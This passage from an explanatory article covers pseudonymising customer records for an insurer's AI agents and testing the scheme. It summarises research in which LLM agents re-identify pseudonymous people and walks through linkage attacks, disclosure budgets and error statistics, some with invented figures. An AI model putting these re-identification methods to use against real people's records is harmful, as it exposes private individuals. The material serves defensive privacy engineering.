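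Conversations with an AI system are closer to an agent's records. The AI company Anthropic published 125 partly redacted interviews its model had conducted with scientists. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent with web search the profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't confirm this. An earlier attack by Li had named six of 24. Scientists publish under their own names, which makes them unusually easy to find.

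Other results in Lermen and colleagues' review are mixed. Du and colleagues (2025) report that four cooperating agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia text. An expertly anonymised court decision is probably a better example for an insurer to follow than a Reddit history.

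Letting time pass between sessions protects people only gradually. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* tracked the apps that 3.5 million people used over 12 months and found that each person's set of apps changed slowly, at a roughly constant monthly rate. Maria's car, town and doctor probably change more slowly than her apps.

### Generalising details

An insurer can replace a detail with a broader one, such as a town with its state. Suppose one customer in 256 lives in Freiburg, one in 16 drives a Golf, and the two details are independent. One customer in 4,096 then matches Maria on both. If she is one of 10,000 customers with a session in September, an observer who sees a session matching both details can be about 29% confident that it is hers.

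If the layer writes "Baden-Württemberg", which applies to one customer in eight, and "small car", which applies to one in four, then one customer in 32 matches both and the confidence falls to 0.3%. This fails if any message still names the garage in Freiburg, so the layer has to generalise related details together.

How much making details less exact affects the results depends on whether the task needs the exact details. In Yu and colleagues' tests, turning sizes, dates and counts into broad categories changed the quality of the plans by only 0.2%. But a claim for hail damage depends on where and when it hailed. The insurer could have ordinary software check the weather records and send the planner the message "hail confirmed for this date and place", so the planner doesn't need the actual date or place.

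Fixed categories are safer than letting a model choose the broader wording. Ma and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite sensitive details in more general terms. This only slightly reduced the share of exact identifiers that reached the agent's final action, from 13.7% without any protection to 12.9%. The agent's helpfulness fell by only 0.15 points on their scale from 0 to 3.

### Withholding fields

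The layer can also leave out details that a subagent doesn't need, so that those details can't be used to link records. The payment subagent, for example, doesn't need information about what Maria drives, where she lives or what was wrong with her back.

PlanTwin takes this approach furthest, since its planner never reads the files at all. Yu and colleagues' headline loss of less than 2.2% comes from switching PlanTwin's own privacy steps on and off. A comparison with planners that read everything is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the planner chose the right operations, the results were:

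| Planner | Reads the raw files | Sees only PlanTwin's descriptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.010 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 | 0.024 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 | 0.143 |

The difference for Kimi K2.5 was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell much more, so an insurer should run this comparison with the planner it intends to use. The score covers only the choice of operations, so a planner might score well and still write Maria a poor letter because it lacked information about what had happened to her.

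A detail is hardest to withhold when it matters only occasionally. A subagent that never sees diagnoses can't notice when one rules out the treatment on a bill. The insurer can let the subagent ask for a diagnosis when it needs one, but then has to limit how often the subagent asks.

### Disclosure budgets

A disclosure budget sets such a limit by giving every field a weight and capping the total weight revealed about each object. In PlanTwin, a file's type has a weight of 0.5, its role 2, and its connection to another file 3, because connections identify files particularly well. Showing the same field again adds nothing to the total. The system does not reveal a field that would take the total over the limit.

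Yu and colleagues varied the limit while measuring the quality of the plans:

| Limit, compared with the default | Plan quality |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.513 |
| One half | 0.639 |
| Three quarters | 0.801 |
| Default | 0.801 |
| One and a half times | 0.783 |

The planner performed just as well when the limit was cut by a quarter, but much worse when it was halved. An insurer could lower its own limit step by step until the agent's work gets worse.

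They also kept the same budgets running through 58 consecutive tasks. Average quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but on programming tasks, which repeatedly used the same files, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The system excluded eight objects because they had no budget left. A regular customer's budget would run out in the same way, and an agent that can no longer see anything about a customer has to pass the case to a member of staff.

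Yu and colleagues show that ε can't exceed the budget if the deduction for each field is at least the natural logarithm of the number of values the field can take. File type has six possible values, so its deduction should be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. PlanTwin deducts 0.5, which would be too little even for a field with two values. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the prototype's default settings.

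Another theorem is meant to limit how far the group of candidates shrinks, but it can also fail when some values are rare. Its proof assumes that revealing a field with two possible values leaves at least half the group. If 99 of 100 customers insure a car and one insures a boat, revealing "boat" leaves one candidate, although the theorem gives a minimum of 50.

An insurer can fix this by scoring each detail by how rare its value is and capping the total. A detail shared by one customer in eight would score ln 8, or 2.08, and one shared by one in 10,000 would score 9.2. To keep at least 20 candidates out of 1,048,576, the insurer could cap the total at ln(1,048,576/20), or 10.9. That cap allows five of the three-bit details in the earlier example, which leave 32 candidates, and the layer would refuse the sixth. A refusal can suggest that the detail is rare, so the layer should make a refused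 field look the same as an empty one.

The budget has to be tied to Maria's customer number, which only the layer can see. If it reset with each new pseudonym, seven sessions could reveal seven details, and an observer who linked the sessions could combine all seven, as in the last row of the first table. But a lifetime budget will run out for a customer who stays for 30 years. The insurer could restore part of it whenever it deletes old logs, as long as the model provider has deleted its copies too.

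| Measure | Cost to the agent's work | What can still link sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising into fixed categories | Very small in PlanTwin, larger where the exact detail matters | Combinations of broad details, especially rare ones |
| Withholding fields | From almost nothing to 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the planner | The remaining fields, timing and related facts |
| Disclosure budget | None at three quarters of PlanTwin's default, severe at one quarter | Whatever the agent reveals before the limit |

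An insurer should start by withholding most fields, because withholding is the simplest of the three methods to check. Generalising suits details that a planner needs in some form, and a budget limits the gradual accumulation of details that the other two methods don't prevent. Yu and colleagues measured all three on files, so the drawbacks could be quite different for an agent that deals with people.

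### What a new pseudonym still prevents

Even if an observer can link Maria's sessions by their text, the insurer still protects her by changing her pseudonym, because the sessions can no longer be joined exactly on a shared identifier. Under a permanent pseudonym, a colleague can find all 12 of her messages with one log search. With session pseudonyms, the colleague would have to guess which details recur and check the candidates, and might settle on another customer who drives a Golf in Freiburg.

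Rotation also gives a linking model fewer details to match against other records, because each pseudonym covers fewer messages. In Lermen and colleagues' film experiment, the share of users found rose from one in 30 to almost half when there were more details to match. Even on the long Reddit profiles, an attacker who wanted to be right 99% of the time had to leave two thirds of the users unidentified.

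The cost of an attack still matters, though less than it used to. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their agent tried to identify on the web. At that price, trying to identify all 200,000 customers of Maria's insurer would cost $200,000 to $800,000. Linking sessions within a single log would probably be much cheaper, because the observer already has all the records and doesn't need to search the web. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but at a lower price.

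They are pessimistic about detecting such attacks, since each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Their more practical suggestions are to limit how fast anyone can retrieve data and to restrict bulk exports. An insurer can do the same with its logs. An employee investigating a complaint needs to open one session and has no reason to download every session from the past year. These limits don't bind a model provider that stores the messages itself, so there the insurer has to rely on what it removes from the text and on a contract requiring the provider to delete the rest.

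## Testing whether a mapping scheme works

How well a mapping works depends on the insurer's own agent and records, so the insurer has to test it before launch. This takes a utility test to check whether the agent still acts on the right person and a linkage test to check which records an observer can still link together.

### The same tasks under five mappings

The utility test runs the same set of tasks five times, changing only the pseudonyms between runs. The customers are invented and the bank is simulated, so a wrong payment harms nobody. Each task has an answer key that lists the person each mention refers to and the correct payments, letters and record changes.

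The tasks must be long enough for the five mappings to differ. In Maria's reopened hail claim, for instance, the agent pays 1,840 euros in June. In July the garage sends a corrected invoice for 1,910 euros, and the agent has to find its June note and pay her the remaining 70 euros. Her husband Martin has a claim open at the same time.

| Mapping | What the agent calls Maria | Likely cause if results are worse than in the row above |
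|---|---|---|
| Raw names | Maria Keller throughout | – |
| Task pseudonyms | PERSON_4be1 in June and July | Replacing names at all |
| Session pseudonyms | PERSON_4be1 in June, PERSON_90d3 in July | Converting the saved notes |
| Agent pseudonyms | A different pseudonym for each agent in each session | The translation service |
| Turn pseudonyms | A new pseudonym every turn | The agent can no longer follow her |

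The run with raw names shows how often the agent fails for reasons unrelated to pseudonyms. With turn pseudonyms, the agent should do badly. If it doesn't, the tasks never required it to tell people apart, and good results with the other mappings are little evidence that those mappings work.

### Counting the errors

The insurer finds false splits and false merges by comparing the agent's notes with the answer key. Researchers who link records usually score such groupings by pairs. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) defines pairwise precision as the share of joined pairs that belong together, and pairwise recall as the share of true pairs that the system joined.

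Suppose a task mentions Maria five times and Martin three times, which makes 10 + 3 = 13 pairs of mentions that refer to the same person. If the agent assigns one of Maria's mentions to Martin, each of them has four mentions, or six pairs. Of those 12 pairs, 9 are correct, so precision is 9/12 (75%) and recall is 9/13 (69%). The mistake lowers precision by grouping a mention of Maria with Martin's, and lowers recall by separating it from her other four.

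Pair counts give most weight to people with many mentions, since 12 mentions form 66 pairs and two mentions form one. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) also warns that pairwise scores can look too optimistic when users care about the final person rather than the individual records. The insurer should therefore also count the tasks in which the agent split one person into several or merged different people into one.

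An action on the wrong person is any payment, letter or record change that the agent attempts for someone other than the person in the key. Blocked attempts should count too, because the pseudonymising layer may not block the next one.

The insurer should count altered, lost and invented placeholders separately, and check restored names against the answer key instead of the mapping table. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, an earlier version of the checking program found no failed restorations in 1,520 answers, partly because it compared each name with the value stored in the mapping table, which was sometimes wrong. When a stricter version checked the same answers against the names in the documents, 5% to 6% of the Russian name placeholders failed.

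A task succeeds only if the agent takes every action in the key and no others.

### Why a small test misses namesakes

Binette, York and colleagues studied a system that works out which US patents belong to the same inventor. In a small experiment, they knew that a linking program's precision, the share of joined pairs that were correct, was 52%. When they calculated precision in the usual way, on samples of inventors, it was always above 80% and usually close to 100%. The number of possible false links grows with the square of the number of records, so a small sample contains few people whom a program could confuse.

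The same would happen at the insurer. Suppose 5,000 pairs among its 200,000 customers share a full name. A random sample of 200 customers would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including both members of any given pair, so the expected number of namesake pairs in the sample is 0.005. The insurer has to add namesakes and married couples to the sample deliberately.

The test's overall error rate will then be higher than the rate in everyday work, because difficult cases are overrepresented in the test. To correct this, the insurer can measure how common namesakes are in its customer database and weight the results accordingly. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure the homonymy rate and defines it as the share of people who have a name on record that also appears for someone else.

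### Comparing mappings on the same tasks

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a mapping could score well just because it was tested on easier ones. Suppose the agent completes 270 of 300 tasks with raw names and 263 with session pseudonyms, a drop of 2.3 percentage points. If each mapping were tested on a different set of 300 tasks, the margin of error on that drop would be about 5 points either way, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

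If the insurer runs the same 300 tasks with both mappings, it can ignore every task that had the same outcome under both. Suppose 8 tasks succeeded only with raw names and 1 succeeded only with session pseudonyms, so the success rate was 2.3 percentage points lower with pseudonyms. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the pseudonyms probably did some harm. If the counts were 35 and 28, the drop would be the same size, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

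Yu and colleagues also compared their planners on identical tasks. An insurer should alternate between the mappings during the test, so that an update to the provider's model doesn't affect only one of them.

### What zero errors in 300 tasks allows

If the agent never acts on the wrong person in 300 independent tasks, the true error rate may still be as high as about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 tasks without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks approximates this limit.

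An insurer whose agent makes 50,000 payments a year could therefore pass this test and still send about 500 of them to the wrong person. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without an error. The benchmark's stricter formula uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which would raise the limit for 300 tasks to 1.2%.

Independence matters as much as the number of tasks. If the insurer writes 30 tasks and runs each with ten different sets of names, a flaw in one task may appear in all ten runs or in none. In the worst case, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent tasks, and the error rate could still be as high as 9.5% even if the test finds no errors.

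### A linkage test in three versions

In the linkage test, an attacker receives two records from different scopes and scores how likely it is that they are about the same person. The insurer knows the correct answer from its mapping tables. It can use its own past sessions for the test if the law allows this and it runs the attack on its own computers.

The test resembles the game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), in which an attacker receives an example and tries to work out whether it was in a model's training data. A coin toss decides whether the example comes from the training data or is new. For linkage, the coin would decide whether the two records come from one customer or two.

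The insurer should run the attack three times on the same records:

- With pseudonyms only, the attacker sees Maria's person, account and policy pseudonyms but no other text.
- With content only, the attacker sees the text and the times, while letters that start again in each record replace the pseudonyms (PERSON_A, PERSON_B).
- With both, the attacker sees what a real observer would see.

The following results are invented. An attacker that can read the logs tries to link the records of 1,000 people, each with one record in June and one in September. Each result is the number of people whose two records the attacker linked while keeping at least 90% of its matches correct.

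| The attacker sees | Permanent pseudonyms | Session pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Content only | 34 | 34 |
| Both | 1,000 | 35 |

Rotation reduces the number of linked people from 1,000 to 35. The content alone links 34, which no change of pseudonym can prevent. The one extra link may be due to chance or to a fault in the pseudonyms, so somebody should check that record.

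Each observer needs a separate test that uses only the records it can read. The test for the company that hosts the payment subagent would use that subagent's messages, and the test for the operator of the memory store would use the saved notes. The log reader also needs a test with pairs from two subagents in one session, to show whether agent pseudonyms help. The bank needs no test because it receives real names.

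Testing with a weak attack can make a poor scheme look safe. Carlini and colleagues built an attack that succeeded ten times as often as earlier ones when few false alarms were allowed, and they warn that methods that withstood the older attacks may not withstand theirs. The insurer should attack its scheme with at least a simple text search and a language model, after tuning both on other customers' records. Lermen and colleagues also tuned their attack on one set of users and tested it on another.

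### One true pair in a thousand

An attack that looks accurate on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs can be almost useless on a real log. With 1,000 people and one record for each in two sessions, an observer can form 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs. Only 1,000 of them concern the same person. Suppose the attacker finds 80% of those:

| Share of non-matching pairs wrongly linked | Correct links | Wrong links | Precision |
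|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 800 | About 100 | 89% |

In a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate would have 99% precision. In the log, 13 of the same attacker's 14 links would be wrong. To reach 99% precision in the log, the attacker could wrongly link only about 8 in every million non-matching pairs.

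Carlini and colleagues prefer to report true-positive and false-positive rates because these don't depend on how common matches are. The insurer can measure both rates in the test and calculate the precision for a log the size of its own.

The calculation also has to allow for customers who never return. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for an attacker who takes one record at a time and either names its best match or gives none:

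precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching record. Among those people, the attacker names the right match for a share T and a wrong match for a share W. Among people who have no matching record, the attacker names a match for a share F. With T = 40%, W = 2% and F = 3%, precision is 95% if every customer returns in September, but 58% if only one in ten does.

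Even if few customers returned, an attacker could still identify some of them. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, their attack could find about 9% of the users who had one, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. Some profiles were distinctive enough to recognise with confidence.

### Why averages hide the people at most risk

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but among the insurer's 200,000 customers, the first would expose 200 people with certainty, while the second would be practically useless.

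A real attack they tested was 60% accurate, but only 48% of the examples it most confidently identified as training data were in the training data. They therefore recommend measuring how many true cases an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), recent work on these attacks uses this as its main measure.

For linkage, accuracy is even less informative. In the log of a million pairs, a program that linked nothing would be 99.9% accurate. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) instead recommends the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and ignores the pairs that a program correctly leaves unlinked. But the F-measure is still an average over everyone in the test.

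Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in the linkage test have rare details, such as a sailing boat or an unusual illness. The attacker links 30 of them and only 5 of the other 900. The average risk is 3.5%, but the risk for people with rare details is 30%. If only one person in 100 had such details, the average would fall below 1%, but the risk for those people would still be 30%.

The insurer should define the group before the test, for example as everyone whose combination of details is shared by fewer than 20 customers. It also needs to test enough of these people, because even if it finds none of 50, the true rate could still be 5.8%. Binette, Baek and colleagues recommend comparing errors with each person's features, which could show the insurer what details make linking easy.

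### Checks for faults in the mapping

Some faults are easier to find by searching the records than by running an attack:

1. Search all messages, file names, tool calls and error reports for pseudonyms that occur in more than one scope. Random 64-bit pseudonyms almost never repeat by chance, so any repeat is a fault.
2. Restart a server in the middle of a task, run two servers at once, and read a note from one customer's session in another's. No pseudonym should ever stand for two people.
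3. Draw a line between any two pseudonyms that appear in the same message. No chain of lines should connect a person's old pseudonym to the new one.
4. Delete a test session's mapping, and give a colleague everything that remains, including the master key, the session log, the customer list and the backups. The colleague should be unable to name anyone behind 100 of the old pseudonyms.

Drawing lines also reveals chains that run through another person. If Maria and Martin appear together before and after her pseudonym changes while his stays the same, his pseudonym links her old one to her new one. The insurer should also plant a fault of each kind to test whether its checks find it.

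### The insurer's acceptance table

The insurer should set its thresholds before it sees any results. In the benchmark, a result counts as meeting or missing a threshold only if its whole 95% interval lies on the corresponding side, and is otherwise undetermined.

The table below applies a simplified version of this rule to session pseudonyms, using illustrative thresholds and invented results. The 95% limit is the highest rate consistent with the result, except for people with rare details, where it is the lowest. The linkage rows cover only the log reader and count people as above, with at least 90% of the attacker's matches correct.

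| Test | Threshold | Result | 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on the wrong person | At most 0.5% of tasks | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | Undetermined |
| False merges | At most 1% of tasks | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | Met |
| False splits | At most 5% of tasks | 6 of 300 | 3.9% | Met |
| Broken placeholders | At most 3% of tasks | 2 of 300 | 2.1% | Met |
| Task success compared with raw names | At most 5 points lower | 2.3 points lower | 4.4 points | Met |
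| People linked by pseudonyms only | At most 1% | 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% | Met |
| People linked by both, ordinary details | At most 5% | 5 of 900 | 1.2% | Met |
| People linked by both, rare details | At most 5% | 30 of 100 | 22% | Not met |
| Pseudonyms found in two scopes | None | None | – | Met |
| Pseudonyms that stand for two people | None | None | – | Met |
| Chains from an old pseudonym to a new one | None | 2 customers | – | Not met |
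| Names recovered after deletion | None of 100 | None | – | Met |

With these results, the insurer shouldn't launch yet. It has to find out why two customers' pseudonyms did not change together. Changing pseudonyms more often would do little to protect the people with rare details, because 34 of the 35 people linked were linked by content alone. The layer has to withhold or generalise more details. To meet the threshold for actions on the wrong person, the insurer would need about 600 tasks without an error.

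Those should be new tasks, since the insurer will have used the old ones to correct its system. The benchmark's author used six sets of test documents this way, improving the software after each. Before running the seventh, he published its files and rules and committed to reporting the result, whatever it was.
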